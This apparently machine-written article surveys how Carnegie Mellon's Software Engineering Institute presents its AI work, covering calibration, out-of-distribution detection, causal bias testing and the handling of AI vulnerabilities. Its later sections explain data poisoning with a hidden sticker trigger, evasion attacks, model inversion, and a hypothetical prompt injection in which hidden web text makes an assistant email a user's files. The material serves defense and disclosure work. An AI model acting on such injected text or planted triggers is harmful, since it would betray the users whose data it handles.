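# The SEI Blog, SEI Podcast Series and SEI Research Review: how Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute presents its AI work

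## The institute and its three venues

Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research center in Pittsburgh sponsored by the US Department of Defense (DoD). Its staff work on software engineering, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. They also help bring research results into use in government or industry, which the institute calls "transition". Since about 2018 the SEI has explained its AI work to outsiders through three regular venues. Its researchers write articles for the SEI Blog, give interviews on the SEI Podcast Series, and present funded projects at the SEI Research Review. The intended audience is broadly the people who build, buy and test software for defense.

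### The institute

The SEI is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which means an outside organization runs it to do long-term research for a government sponsor. Carnegie Mellon's president, Farnam Jahanian, told staff in a June 2025 message that the DoD has only two such centers at universities and that the SEI is the only one that works exclusively on software. Some accounts date the institute to 1984 and others to 1985. It was established in December 1984 and began work early the next year, according to *U.S. Government Renews Mission for CMU's Software Engineering Institute*, a press release reposted by Webull.

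In June 2025 the DoD renewed the university's contract to run the institute for five years from July 1, 2025, with a ceiling of $1.5 billion. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center at Hanscom Air Force Base awarded the contract without competing bids, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial intelligence (AI)*. The SEI may well receive less than the ceiling. Carnegie Mellon University's *Paul Nielsen to Conclude Over Two Decades of Guiding the SEI's Growth* puts the institute's total funding under its long-serving director at nearly $3 billion, from the DoD, other federal agencies and industry. The new contract allows for about half that in five years. At the time of the renewal the SEI had 675 employees, with offices in Pittsburgh and Washington.

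Nielsen, a retired Air Force major general who had earlier commanded the Air Force Research Laboratory, announced in February 2026 that he would step down once the university found a successor. On November 2, 2026, the university named Jason M. Brown the next director and chief executive in a release issued by the institute, *Carnegie Mellon University Names Jason Brown Next Director and CEO* (2026).

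### AI engineering and the divisions that do it

The SEI took up AI fairly late. Its mission in the *2018 SEI Year in Review*, to advance the technologies and practices needed to "acquire, develop, operate, and sustain software ...", does not mention AI. The *CMU SEI Overview* (2022) lists "AI Engineering" as an addition to the original charge of improving the practice of software engineering and cybersecurity.

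The AI Division dates from 2021. In June of that year, the SEI appointed Matthew Gaston to lead it (Leishman, 2021, *Matthew Gaston to Head AI Division at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute*). Until then, Gaston had run the institute's Emerging Technology Center. He had worked at General Dynamics and the National Security Agency before joining the SEI.

The clearest account of the new division's purpose is a talk its director gave that November, *The Beginnings of AI Engineering* (Gaston, 2021). Gaston began by contrasting traditional programs with machine-learning systems. In a traditional program, a programmer writes explicit instructions, engineers can take the whole apart and study the pieces, and the same input gives the same result. A machine-learning system gets its behavior from data, and its inner workings are opaque and its behavior hard to predict. Gaston considered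 ordinary software engineering critical to building reliable AI systems but said it leaves gaps. As an example, he showed a standard diagram of how a team moves a machine-learning model from development into production, and asked where in it anyone does the testing, evaluation, verification and validation. That stage matters most to a defense buyer because it is when someone decides whether the system is fit to use.

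Gaston's answer was a discipline with three pillars, which came out of a workshop on AI engineering for defense and national security in 2019:

- **Scalable AI** keeps up with the size, speed and complexity of a mission. It covers the management of data and models, and the algorithms and computing infrastructure beneath them.
- **Robust and secure AI** works reliably in the face of uncertainty or threat. Testing and evaluation belong here, along with design against attacks.
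- **Human-centered AI** works with and for people. That includes understanding the setting in which people will use a system, dividing work between them and the machine, and keeping critical oversight of it.

The pillars are best read as headings for a research agenda. They do not specify which test a program office should run or what score is good enough. A single score would not be enough, because Gaston's slides list several things to trade off against each other, starting with accuracy on the task and including the cost of training and running the model, its robustness, its interpretability and the size of the device it has to run on. Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission*, an account of the 2025 contract, credits the SEI with having helped to establish AI engineering as a discipline. The university is the SEI's parent organization, so its judgment deserves some caution.

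A good part of the SEI's AI work happens outside its AI Division. The CERT Division, the institute's cybersecurity arm, grew out of the response to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988, and its work now includes the security of AI systems. Touhill, a retired Air Force brigadier general, became its director during Nielsen's tenure, as the institute announced in *Former Federal CISO Touhill Named New Director*. Researchers in the Software Solutions Division also work on AI, including on tests of whether a model is reliable.

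### The blog

Each post on the SEI Blog lists its authors and a topic. In late 2025 the blog's front page included a post by Joseph McIlvenny on radio-frequency attacks, under "Cyber-Physical Systems", and one by Bon Jin Koo and three colleagues, under "Security Vulnerabilities". Koo's post described updates to a framework that helps organizations decide which software flaws to deal with first. Posts like these require some technical background, so they suit working engineers and security analysts better than general readers.

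In September 2019 Tom Longstaff published an early SEI post on AI, "What Engineers Need to Know about Artificial Intelligence". He had joined as chief technology officer the year before, with responsibility for the institute's technical strategy and its program of funded research. More than a year later, the Software Engineering Institute's *Bringing it all Together* (2020), the program entry for a session at the 2020 Research Review, still recommended the post to attendees as Longstaff's "recent blog".

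### The podcast

The podcast is older than the institute's interest in AI. According to one directory's listing for the Software Engineering Institute, it began in 2006 and had 431 episodes by June 2026, totaling about 180 hours. Half the episodes run 24 minutes or less, and most last between 19 and 31 minutes. The busiest year was 2013, with 32 episodes.

On the podcast, an SEI staff member usually interviews a colleague about the colleague's work. The questions are well informed, but an interviewer from the same institute has little reason to press a colleague on weak results. The June 11, 2026 episode covered a framework that a team under Violet Turri in the AI Division had developed for evaluating large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. *SEI Podcasts* describes the intended users as teams building anything from customer-service chatbots to tools for intelligence analysis.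 The episode lasts sixteen and a half minutes, which is long enough to explain why such a framework is needed and roughly how it works, but hardly long enough to go through the evidence for it.

In 2018 the podcast ran episodes on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), including one on adversarial machine learning. AI has since become a much larger subject. From June through December 2025, three of the podcast's 12 episodes had AI or LLMs in their titles. Between January 15 and August 6, 2026, at least seven of 13 did.

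These are small numbers, and titles are a crude measure. "Protecting AI Systems Against Data Poisoning" is plainly about AI, since data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from. "Temporal Memory Safety in C and C++: An AI-Enhanced Pointer Ownership Model" is mainly about an old class of programming error that AI is used to address. None of the seven AI episodes ran longer than 26 minutes. The two longest episodes of the year so far, at 49 and 41 minutes, dealt with a civilian cybersecurity reserve and with flaws in the firmware that starts a computer. By running time, AI took up about two and a half hours out of nearly five and a half, a little under half.

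The venues also share material. The blog published a post on cloud flow logs (records of the network traffic in a rented data center) in late 2025, and a podcast episode on the same subject followed in January 2026. This repetition helps a busy audience, since some people who would never read a post will listen to an episode. But it adds no evidence, because a method that appears in a post, an episode and a talk may still rest on one project and one team's account of it.

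### The Research Review

Unlike the other two venues, the Research Review chooses its content by how the work was funded. It presents projects that the Department of Defense has paid for as research, as distinct from the help that the SEI gives to particular programs. SEI researchers compete for these funds. According to *Software Engineering Institute Applied Research*, part of the department's budget for fiscal 2016, awards under that budget line go out "on a competitive basis across the SEI".

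The event took place online in 2020. For 2021 the institute published a book, *Research Review 2021* (2021), with short entries on 14 projects, four of which have AI or machine learning in their titles. Each entry names a principal investigator and the collaborators, describes the problem, and relates the project to the SEI's technical objectives. Much of the text is about what a project intends to achieve, so the book is a better guide to what the SEI was working on in 2021 than to what worked. Robert Nord's team, for instance, was building a checker to find places where a program's code departs from its intended design. According to the entry, the tool "will correctly identify" such departures with a precision above 90 percent, a target that would mean more than nine in ten of its alarms were genuine.

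The book also explains the marking on the institute's public slides and reports. "Distribution A" means that anyone may share the material without restriction. A second notice, which appears in Sherman's *SEI Overview* (2023), for example, is the standard statement that the views and findings are the authors' own and not an official government position. The distribution marking matters more for judging the SEI's AI work as a whole. Longstaff's introduction describes the 14 projects as the institute's portfolio of "public research projects", so work that the sponsor has not released would not be among them. Counts of talks and episodes show what the SEI presents to the public, but it could divide its effort quite differently in unreleased work.

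The last documented review took place on November 13, 2024, and no program is known for 2025 or 2026. In its announcement the Software Engineering Institute promised to show how its researchers build partnerships to create methods, prototypes and tools. Longstaff opened the day, and the keynote came from Alexis Bonnell, chief information officer of the Air Force Research Laboratory. Six technical talks of half an hour each followed, as the program for the Software Engineering Institute's *CMU SEI Research Review 2024* (2024) shows:

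| Talk | Speakers | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI Robustness (AIR) | Linda Parker Gates, Nicholas Testa | Models that rely on correlations and mistake them for causes |
| Co-Design for Edge Artificial Intelligence | John Wohlbier | Processors too weak for the machine learning that troops need in the field |
| Detection of inserted malicious code | Will Klieber | Harmful code hidden inside legitimate software |
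| Explainable Verification for Rapid Certification | Bjorn Andersson | Defects in the tools that are supposed to prove software correct |
| Vessel | Kevin Pitstick | Software packages that do not come out identical when someone rebuilds them |
| Large-Scale Assurance | Gabriel Moreno | The cost of rechecking a large system after its parts change |

The schedule had three hours of talks and three and three-quarter hours for breaks, lunch and a reception where researchers stood by posters and gave demonstrations. That time, which has no equivalent on the blog or podcast, may have been more useful than the talks to a visitor from a defense program, because a prototype is easier to judge after asking the person who built it a few questions.

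Only the first two of the six talks in the table were about AI. That is a smaller share than in the 2026 podcasts, although six talks are too few for much of a comparison. Wohlbier, who leads the AI Division's Advanced Computing Lab, presented a project to design chips and software together, so that soldiers could carry lighter equipment with longer battery life and act sooner on what their sensors pick up. Gates and Testa, who presented a tool for checking how far a classifier's results can be trusted, both came from the Software Solutions Division.

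## Measuring when a model can be relied on

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as "truck" or "car". Most classifiers also output a number between 0 and 1 for each class, and users tend to read the highest one as the chance that the answer is right. This is safe only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives at 0.9 are correct. Eric Heim, a machine-learning researcher in the SEI's AI Division, has presented work on calibration at the Research Review and on the blog.

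### Uncertainty in an object detector

In *Knowing When You Don't Know*, presented at the November 2022 Research Review, Heim (2022) showed a National Guard photograph labeled "Friendly Truck" with a confidence of 0.9834. In his example, the system marks a friendly truck on the map if the confidence is at least 0.5, as it is here. Otherwise, it marks an unknown vehicle or moves the robot carrying the camera to get a better look.

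A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Suppose that marking an enemy truck as friendly does nine times as much harm as marking a friendly truck as unknown. If the model's confidence that a truck is friendly is p, the expected harm is 9(1 − p) for the label "friendly" and p for "unknown", so the system should use "friendly" only when p is above 0.9. The truck in the photograph, at 0.98, is also above this threshold, so "friendly" is still the right label if the model is calibrated. If the model is right only 80 percent of the time when it outputs 0.98, the system should mark the truck as unknown.

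Heim divided a model's uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty lies in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and more training data can reduce it. A detector trained on very few pictures of a certain make of truck would have this kind. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data themselves, and more training data will not remove it. If a wall hides half the truck, another thousand training pictures may not show what is behind the wall, but moving the robot might. Knowing which kind is present helps an engineer decide whether to collect more training data.

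Standard detectors already output a probability for each class. Besides taking the largest one, an engineer can compute the entropy of the whole set, which measures how widely the model spreads its bets:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With two classes at 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.47 bits. If "friendly truck" at 0.9834 had a single rival at 0.0166, it would be 0.12 bits. With only two classes, entropy ranks predictions in the same order as the largest probability does, so it adds little. With more classes, predictions with the same largest probability can have different entropies. A prediction of 0.5 for "truck" and 0.5 for "car" has an entropy of 1 bit, while one of 0.5 for "truck" and 0.1 for each of five other classes has 2.16 bits. Entropy does not correct bad calibration, because it is calculated from the same probabilities.

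A detector also has to find where the object is. It normally does this by outputting four coordinates for the corners of a box, with no sign of how sure it is of any of them. Heim's team used a technique called loss attenuation, which he credits to Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal, to make the network output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate (the variance is σ²). In its usual form, training then penalizes the network for each coordinate by

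(y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ ln σ²

where y is the true position. A large σ shrinks the first term and raises the second. If the network misplaces an edge by 10 pixels, the penalty is 13.2 when σ is 2 and only 2.8 when σ is 10. If it misses by 1 pixel, the order reverses: 0.8 against 2.3. The network therefore does best by giving a wide spread where its errors tend to be large and a narrow one elsewhere. The entropy of the resulting bell curves then serves as a measure of uncertainty about position.

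Heim labeled his quantitative results preliminary. In example scenes, the detector's uncertainty rose when objects overlapped or one hid another. In his charts, uncertainty tended to be higher when the detector got an object's class or position wrong. He first wrote that increases in uncertainty "seem to correspond to errors", then dropped the "seem" in his closing slides. He planned to combine the two findings to tell users when a bounding box was probably wrong and why, for instance because the object was leaving the frame.

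This is encouraging, but for a robot that acts on a threshold, it also matters how many wrong detections come with high confidence, and Heim's summary doesn't give that figure. He did list separate work with John Kirchenbauer and Jacob Oaks on metrics for how accurately a model expresses its uncertainty. The box method also leaves a gap, because Kendall and Gal designed loss attenuation to capture noise in the data and used a different method for uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge. That lack of knowledge is the main problem for a detector in unfamiliar terrain.

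### Inputs unlike the training data

In 2025, Heim and his colleague Cole Frank took up that problem in an SEI blog post, *Out of Distribution Detection*. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data a model learned from. In the post's opening example, a surveillance system that learned to recognize vehicles in the desert is used in a snowy mountain region and starts to mistake civilian vehicles for military targets. Heim and Frank write that they regularly face such challenges in their work for the DoD, but they describe no actual case.

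Heim and Frank use two working definitions of an out-of-distribution input. Either it comes from a different distribution, on which the model performs unexpectedly, or its probability under the training distribution is extremely low. Their example of the first is a child's face, for a system that learned from adults' faces. They don't require zero probability because most of the usual statistical distributions, including the bell curve, allow any value. If tanks average 30 mph with a standard deviation of 10, a bell curve still gives a tank at 200 mph a tiny probability above zero.

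Heim and Frank sort the detection methods into three families. Some methods use only the data and ignore the model's task. Anomaly detection looks for points that deviate from the rest, with or without labeled examples of anomalies. Density estimation fits a probability curve to the training data and flags inputs where the curve is very low. These methods are mature for tables with a few columns, but they work less well on images and sensor arrays, which have thousands of dimensions. Someone also has to set the threshold for what counts as too unusual, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

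Another family of methods builds awareness of uncertainty into a new model. An engineer can train a classifier to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Other options are a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a range of plausible values for each parameter, and an ensemble, a group of models trained separately. If the members of an ensemble disagree about an input, they probably had too little data of that sort, so this family does address epistemic uncertainty. These methods complicate training and require more computing, which is a problem for a small drone or a device that troops carry.

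The methods that take the least effort add a check to an existing model. The simplest flags any input on which the model's confidence falls below a threshold, as in the truck example. More elaborate versions look for unusual patterns in the model's internal activity. Heim and Frank call these methods practical but "somewhat heuristic". That seems too generous to the simplest version, because a standard classifier must divide a total probability of 1 among the classes it knows. A vehicle of an unknown type therefore still gets a known label, sometimes with a high score. A confidence threshold would miss the failure in the post's other opening example, in which a medical system confidently recommends the wrong treatment for a new kind of wound.

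Heim and Frank write that every method in the three families assumes something about what normal data look like, and that developers can seldom verify the assumption for every place a system might go. Probably no method will catch every unreliable prediction. They conclude that detection should be "a last line of defense", behind rigorous testing, monitors for known kinds of failure, and an analysis of the conditions the model can handle.

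This is sound advice for a program manager, but it leaves out most of the research that would help an engineer choose. The post has no formulas, experiments or error rates, and it does not mention the uncertain boxes from the 2022 talk. The missing error rates matter most, because unfamiliar inputs may be rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is out of distribution, and a detector catches 95 percent of those while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the ordinary ones. It will flag about 51 of every 1,000 images, and on average only one of those will be out of distribution, so operators may soon stop checking the flagged images.

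A team could measure such rates on its own data, and the post points to an SEI tool, Portend, that may help. According to the SEI blog's topic page, *Artificial Intelligence Engineering*, Portend simulates drift, a gradual change in the data a model receives, and identifies metrics that detect it while the model is in operation. This is a useful way to test an alarm, but only against changes the team thought to simulate, and presumably nobody had thought of the snow in the opening example.

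### Cause, correlation and the AIR tool

A model that has learned to rely on the wrong feature can also fail on inputs that look ordinary. The AI Robustness (AIR) tool is used to check for this problem. Linda Parker Gates leads the project, and Nicholas Testa, a data scientist, has given the fullest public account of the method.

The trouble it addresses is confounding, in which a third factor influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. Testa (2024), in *Using end-to-end Causal Inference to Assess AI/ML Classifier Health*, illustrates it with the distance to a target, the success of a mission and the base from which the mission starts. Some invented numbers show how it works:

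| | Near targets | Distant targets |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 72 of 80 succeed (90%) | 18 of 20 succeed (90%) |
| Base B | 10 of 20 succeed (50%) | 40 of 80 succeed (50%) |
| Both bases | 82 of 100 succeed (82%) | 58 of 100 succeed (58%) |

Within each base, distance makes no difference to the success rate. Across all the missions, distance appears to lower the rate by 24 percentage points because Base A succeeds more often and flies most of the short missions. A classifier that relies on distance will predict fairly well until a commander sends Base A to the distant targets, and then it will be badly wrong. Test data from the old pattern of missions would not reveal the problem.

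The remedy is to compare like with like. One takes the difference between distant and near missions within each base, then averages the differences, weighting each base by its share of all missions. Here that gives 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.90) + 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.50) = 0, the correct effect of distance if base is the only confounder. AIR automates this kind of comparison for cases in which nobody knows beforehand which factors to hold fixed. Testa describes three steps:

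1. **Causal discovery.** The tool combines the data with the user's prior knowledge to draw a graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects.
2. **Causal identification.** From the graph it finds two alternative sets of variables, Z1 and Z2, either of which should remove the spurious correlation if one adjusts for it.
3. **Causal estimation.** It estimates how much a change in the scenario alters the probability of the outcome, once with each set, and puts a confidence interval around each estimate.

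The user then compares the classifier's own predicted effect with the two intervals. A value inside both means the model is working as intended. A value inside only one is "probably fine", but the user is advised to check some of the data. A value outside both signals significant bias.

In Testa's demonstration, a military unit flies drones from two bases, "Home" and "Away", to take pictures. The unit built several classifiers to predict whether a mission would succeed and kept the best one, but the choice of base sometimes seemed to have almost no effect on its predictions. In the AIR analysis, the classifier's value fell outside both intervals. Testa advised being wary of its predictions for this use and looking at the sensitivity of the region and the urgency of the mission when retraining it.

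The tool's results depend heavily on what the user tells it, as those two variables show. Along with the data, the user supplies a file that ranks all the variables by what can cause what. For example, temperature can affect how much ice builds up, but not the reverse. The drone file has 19 variables on nine levels, and only two, urgency and sensitivity, rank above the choice of base. The file therefore left these as the only recorded variables that could influence which base a mission flew from, though the tool still had to find evidence in the data that they did.

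Some such input is unavoidable, because data alone are often not enough to determine which way an arrow points. A missing variable is harder to deal with. Suppose commanders used Away for targets with strong air defenses, and nobody recorded the defenses. The defenses would affect both the choice of base and the chance of success, and adjusting for urgency or sensitivity might not remove their influence. Both intervals could then be wrong in the same direction, and a classifier could fall inside both and still be biased. So agreement between the intervals does not prove the graph right, though sharp disagreement is a useful warning about it.

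The comparison with the classifier also needs care, because the drone data include fuel use and mission length, and both may depend on the base. If an analyst changes only the base in the classifier's input, even an accurate model may seem to show no effect from the base, because it picks up that effect through the other two variables. The analyst would have to let fuel use and mission length change too before calling the model biased.

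Testa names no unit and reports no independent check of the answer, so the demonstration shows how to read the tool's output but not how often that output is right. Testing its accuracy would require a case with a known effect, such as one in which planners had assigned missions to bases at random. No such trial is known. In September 2024, Testa called AIR "still a work in progress" and asked for partners to test it. Two months later, the SEI told visitors to the Research Review that the tool lets users gauge a classifier's performance "with data-based confidence". A year after Testa's request, Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Tool Helps Federal Agencies Detect AI Bias and Build Trust* described AIR as free and open source, quoted Gates as saying that it "fills a critical void", and said that the SEI was looking for DoD partners to use the tool and give feedback.

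Gates and Testa discussed AIR again that November with their colleague Crisanne Nolan in the Software Engineering Institute podcast *From Data to Performance* (2025). Its published description repeats the case against relying on correlations and mentions no trial. The idea behind AIR is good, and the tool may well work, but three public presentations and a university article have not yet given program offices evidence that it does.

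### From classifiers to language models

The case for testing more than accuracy was already familiar at the SEI. Turri, Dzombak and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy*, with Heim among the co-authors, argued that a good score on a test set says too little about whether a system is fit for use. They proposed six questions for a team that is planning its tests:

- What does the team want to learn?
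- What practical obstacles will it meet, such as having no access to the training data?
- Where are the biggest risks?
- What do the chosen metrics mean?
- How will the team deal with the system's scale and complexity?
- How will it look for bias and other unintended behavior?

The paper reports no experiments, and its value lies in its examples. One is a system that spots vehicles from above. On a short reconnaissance mission, false alarms do the most harm because they overwhelm a user who has little time. In long-term surveillance, a missed vehicle matters more. A detector with the same accuracy could therefore suit one job and fail at the other. Turri and colleagues also describe a classifier that recognized cows by the grass around them and failed when a cow stood somewhere else. AIR is used to find this sort of mistake in tables of data. They insist that confidence scores help only if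 someone has calibrated them, and that a team should check this before users see the scores.

They wrote before chatbots came into wide use, and most of their examples involve models with a short list of possible answers. An LLM writes free text, so the earlier measures do not carry over directly. If a model answers "Paris" half the time and "It is Paris" the other half, the entropy of its answers is 1 bit, the maximum for a two-class model, even though it always names the same city. Out-of-distribution inputs are also harder to define for a model trained on a large part of the internet, especially when the buyer cannot inspect the training data.

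The SEI began studying LLMs for intelligence work in 2023 with its Mayflower Project, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sponsored from May to September. One of the project's three questions was how agencies might evaluate the trustworthiness of LLMs across different uses. Shannon Gallagher and Rachel Dzombak, Turri's co-author, presented the findings in an episode listed by the SEI. The blog later published an introduction to evaluating LLM-written summaries, by Gallagher and two colleagues, and a post by Matthew Walsh, David Schulker and Shing-hon Lau on the accuracy, calibration and robustness of LLMs.

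Lau also worked with OpenAI on a white paper about testing LLMs for cybersecurity. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways to Evaluate Large Language Models for Cybersecurity* lists the white paper's four main recommendations, which are to define the real-world task, represent it appropriately, make the evaluation robust and frame the results appropriately. The first two are the difficult ones. In 2024, software could already generate plenty of questions about theory, but tools did not yet exist to produce enough practical scenarios or to let a model work on a running computer system. Evaluators have since made a good deal of progress and now routinely let models act inside isolated test systems.

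Turri's team developed the framework that the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) presented in its June 2026 podcast, "An LLM Evaluation Framework for High-Stakes AI". The public listings for the episode don't name the framework's parts or mention any test of it, although the SEI had by then argued for broader evaluation for at least four years. A convincing test would apply the framework to several LLM systems before release, then check whether those that scored well made fewer serious mistakes in use.

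## Vulnerabilities in AI systems and the response to them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of errors that attackers deliberately cause and of defenses against them, whereas calibration, out-of-distribution detection and AIR mostly deal with errors that no attacker caused. The Software Engineering Institute (2018) released a podcast episode on the subject that November, with Ritwik Gupta of the Emerging Technology Center and Carson Sestili, who had by then left the CERT Division for Google. Since then, the institute's security staff have begun handling flaws in AI systems much as they handle flaws in other software. Someone reports the flaw privately, specialists check it, and the companies concerned try to fix it before it is made public, though the staff have so far made more progress with reporting than with fixing.

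### Learning, doing or revealing the wrong thing

Jonathan Spring, Nathan VanHoudnos and Allen Householder discussed three types of attack on machine-learning systems in the Software Engineering Institute's June 2021 podcast episode *Managing Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Systems*. An attacker can try to make a system learn the wrong thing, do the wrong thing or reveal the wrong thing.

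Data poisoning makes a system learn the wrong thing. Someone who can add pictures to a training set might add pictures of trucks that carry a small yellow sticker and label them "car". The model may then work normally until a truck with such a sticker drives past the camera, and classify that truck as a car.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a model's input rather than the model itself. For example, a simple classifier might multiply each pixel of a picture by a weight, add up the results and answer "truck" if the total is above zero. With 10,000 pixels and weights of average size 0.02, the total for a certain truck might be 1.5. An attacker could shift every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction lowers the total. The total would fall by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2, to −0.5, and the classifier would no longer answer "truck", though a person would hardly notice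 the change. Attacks of this kind also work on neural networks, which are more complicated.

The third type gets information out of a model. In model inversion, an attacker uses the model's answers to reconstruct something about its training data. In membership inference, a related attack, the attacker tries only to find out whether a particular record was in that data. If the data were a cancer clinic's files, the presence of a person's record would be enough to disclose their illness.

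Several detailed taxonomies of such attacks already existed in 2021, but none had an operational focus, according to the episode's description. The three speakers also discussed the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, an attempt to fill that gap.

VanHoudnos was then leading a project called "Train, but Verify", which used the same three headings. His entry in *Research Review 2021* starts from the fact that an attacker needs to break only one security policy, while the defender has to enforce all of them. If a model had a 90 percent chance of withstanding each of the three types of attack, and the chances were independent, it would withstand all three only 73 percent of the time. Most research at the time dealt with a single policy. VanHoudnos pointed out that some DoD systems made high-stakes decisions and had also learned from sensitive data, so they needed protection against at least two types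 of attack at once.

The project, planned for fiscal years 2020 to 2022, aimed to train models that enforce at least two policies together and to verify them against realistic threat models, which are explicit statements of what an attacker knows and can do. The entry contains no measured results, so it does not show whether the team achieved either aim. It describes one working product, Juneberry, a free tool that automates training and comparing many models on many datasets. Juneberry makes experiments easier to repeat, but it does not protect a model.

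### A response team for AI

VanHoudnos, Spring and Householder had also looked at the problem from the defender's side. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021), they and their colleague April Galyardt considered what would change if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a catalog whose numbers give security staff a common way to refer to each flaw. The thought experiment covered both algorithms and "model objects", meaning individual trained models. A flaw in an algorithm may affect every model trained with it, whereas a flaw in one trained model spreads when that model is copied. Academic researchers knew the algorithm flaws well, but the team saw no clear line of communication from those researchers to the people who deploy and manage the systems.

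The SEI set up the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in 2023. According to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team's job is to analyze and respond to threats and security incidents that involve AI, and to lead research on them. The SEI runs the team and draws on experts from across the university. The team's work also covers commercial and lifestyle products, but its priority is critical infrastructure and defense. Paul Nielsen, the SEI's director, warned that adversaries might exploit AI vulnerabilities "against national assets with potentially disastrous consequences".

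At the 2024 RSA Conference, a large security meeting, Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, and Gregory Touhill, the director of the CERT Division, described the team's first months. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, AISIRT was partly operational in August 2023 and fully operational that October. Its four components are incident response, a set of tools for discovering vulnerabilities, a framework for managing them, and a service that monitors the wider situation. McIlvenny used "vulnerabilities" to cover traditional software flaws, weaknesses to adversarial machine learning, and flaws that allow a combined cyber and AI attack. One traditional flaw described in the talk is that programs running on graphics processors, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, can leak memory and expose sensitive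 information even if nothing is wrong with the model.

The speakers gave few figures, though McIlvenny estimated that at least 20 percent of the team's structure would have to evolve. They justified the team with research data that showed a continuous increase in attacks on AI systems and in attacks that use AI, but the magazine's account includes no count of attacks or of cases handled. McIlvenny discussed the team again that September in a 38-minute podcast episode, the Software Engineering Institute's *Best Practices and Lessons Learned in Standing Up an AISIRT* (2024). The episode's description again lists the three kinds of attack but includes no count.

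The lessons from the conference are therefore best taken as the judgment of experienced practitioners. The main lesson was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities", so existing, mature security processes should evolve to cover AI. McIlvenny and Touhill added that complexity makes AI flaws harder to diagnose, that the tools for finding them "aren't there yet", and that AI developers need their own training in secure development. They also recommended simulating attacks throughout development to find material weaknesses early.

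Their main lesson seems right about the consequences of a flaw. If an assistant sends a user's files to a stranger, the user needs help whether the cause was a database error or a cleverly worded prompt, but the repair does depend on the cause.

### How a report becomes a fix

AISIRT inherited the process of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw privately tells those who can fix it before anyone makes it public. The standard SEI text on this process is *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017). In March, Householder proposed adding AI to the guide in an entry in its public issue tracker, *CVD for AI/ML* (2024). He wanted the addition to build on the 2021 thought experiment, and he later linked to a white paper he had written with colleagues on the lessons of handling AI vulnerabilities.

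Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text on a web page can make an AI assistant email a user's files to a stranger. The thought experiment in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* covered six areas of vulnerability management, and the case would pass through them roughly as follows:

1. **Discovery.** The researcher finds the flaw and keeps it private.
2. **Report intake.** The researcher fills in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* (CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center). It has fields for the product, its version, a technical description and the conditions an attack requires. A pseudonym is acceptable. An email with a tracking number follows, and the report then has the status "Pending", as CERT/CC's *Submitting a case* explains.
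3. **Analysis.** Coordinators try to confirm the flaw and judge how serious it is. They may have questions for the researcher before they accept the case.
4. **Coordination.** They bring in the affected vendors through VINCE, the center's online platform. Everyone works in one shared space, which CERT/CC considers faster than having a coordinator carry messages between the parties.
5. **Disclosure.** The center publishes a vulnerability note, usually with a CVE identifier.
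6. **Response.** Users install the vendor's patch or protect themselves in some other way.

AI makes several of these steps harder. Analysis is one, because an LLM can answer the same prompt differently each time. If an attack works one time in 20, a careful coordinator who tries it ten times has a 60 percent chance of never seeing it work (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) and could easily reject a true report. The coordinator would need 59 tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it work at least once.

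Identifying the product also takes more than a version number. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include McIlvenny and the SEI software engineer Gregory Strom, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (through a website, say, or another company's product) and the user's location. Most of the 12 systems collected only the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

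Many AI flaws also involve more than one vendor. The same attack may work on models from several companies, and other businesses build those models into their own products. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. The old process suits AI rather well here, since a coordination center exists to bring rival vendors into one discussion.

The usual process fits AI systems worst at its last step, fixing the flaw. An engineer can usually correct an ordinary program by changing some lines of code, but if the flaw lies in what a model learned, there may be no such lines to change. The developer can instead retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, or restrict what it may do. In the invented case, the assistant could require the user's approval before it sends any file. That would limit the harm, but the model would be as easy to fool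 as before. A company that runs a model on its own servers can make such a change for all its users at once, but it cannot change copies that other people have downloaded.

People also disagree about what belongs in the process. In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued that algorithmic flaws differ enough from software vulnerabilities to need a specialized approach that extends beyond security. For example, a hiring model that ranks women too low harms people without any attacker. CERT/CC's form is for vulnerabilities, so it is probably the wrong place to report such a flaw.

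The SEI has responded by adapting its existing process. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* began as a list of difficulties from a 2014 and 2015 study of internet-connected devices, and the center now considers many of them common to AI systems as well. Adapting the process is a reasonable way to organize reporting and coordination, but it doesn't fix vulnerabilities that have no patch.

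### Taking bad data out of a model

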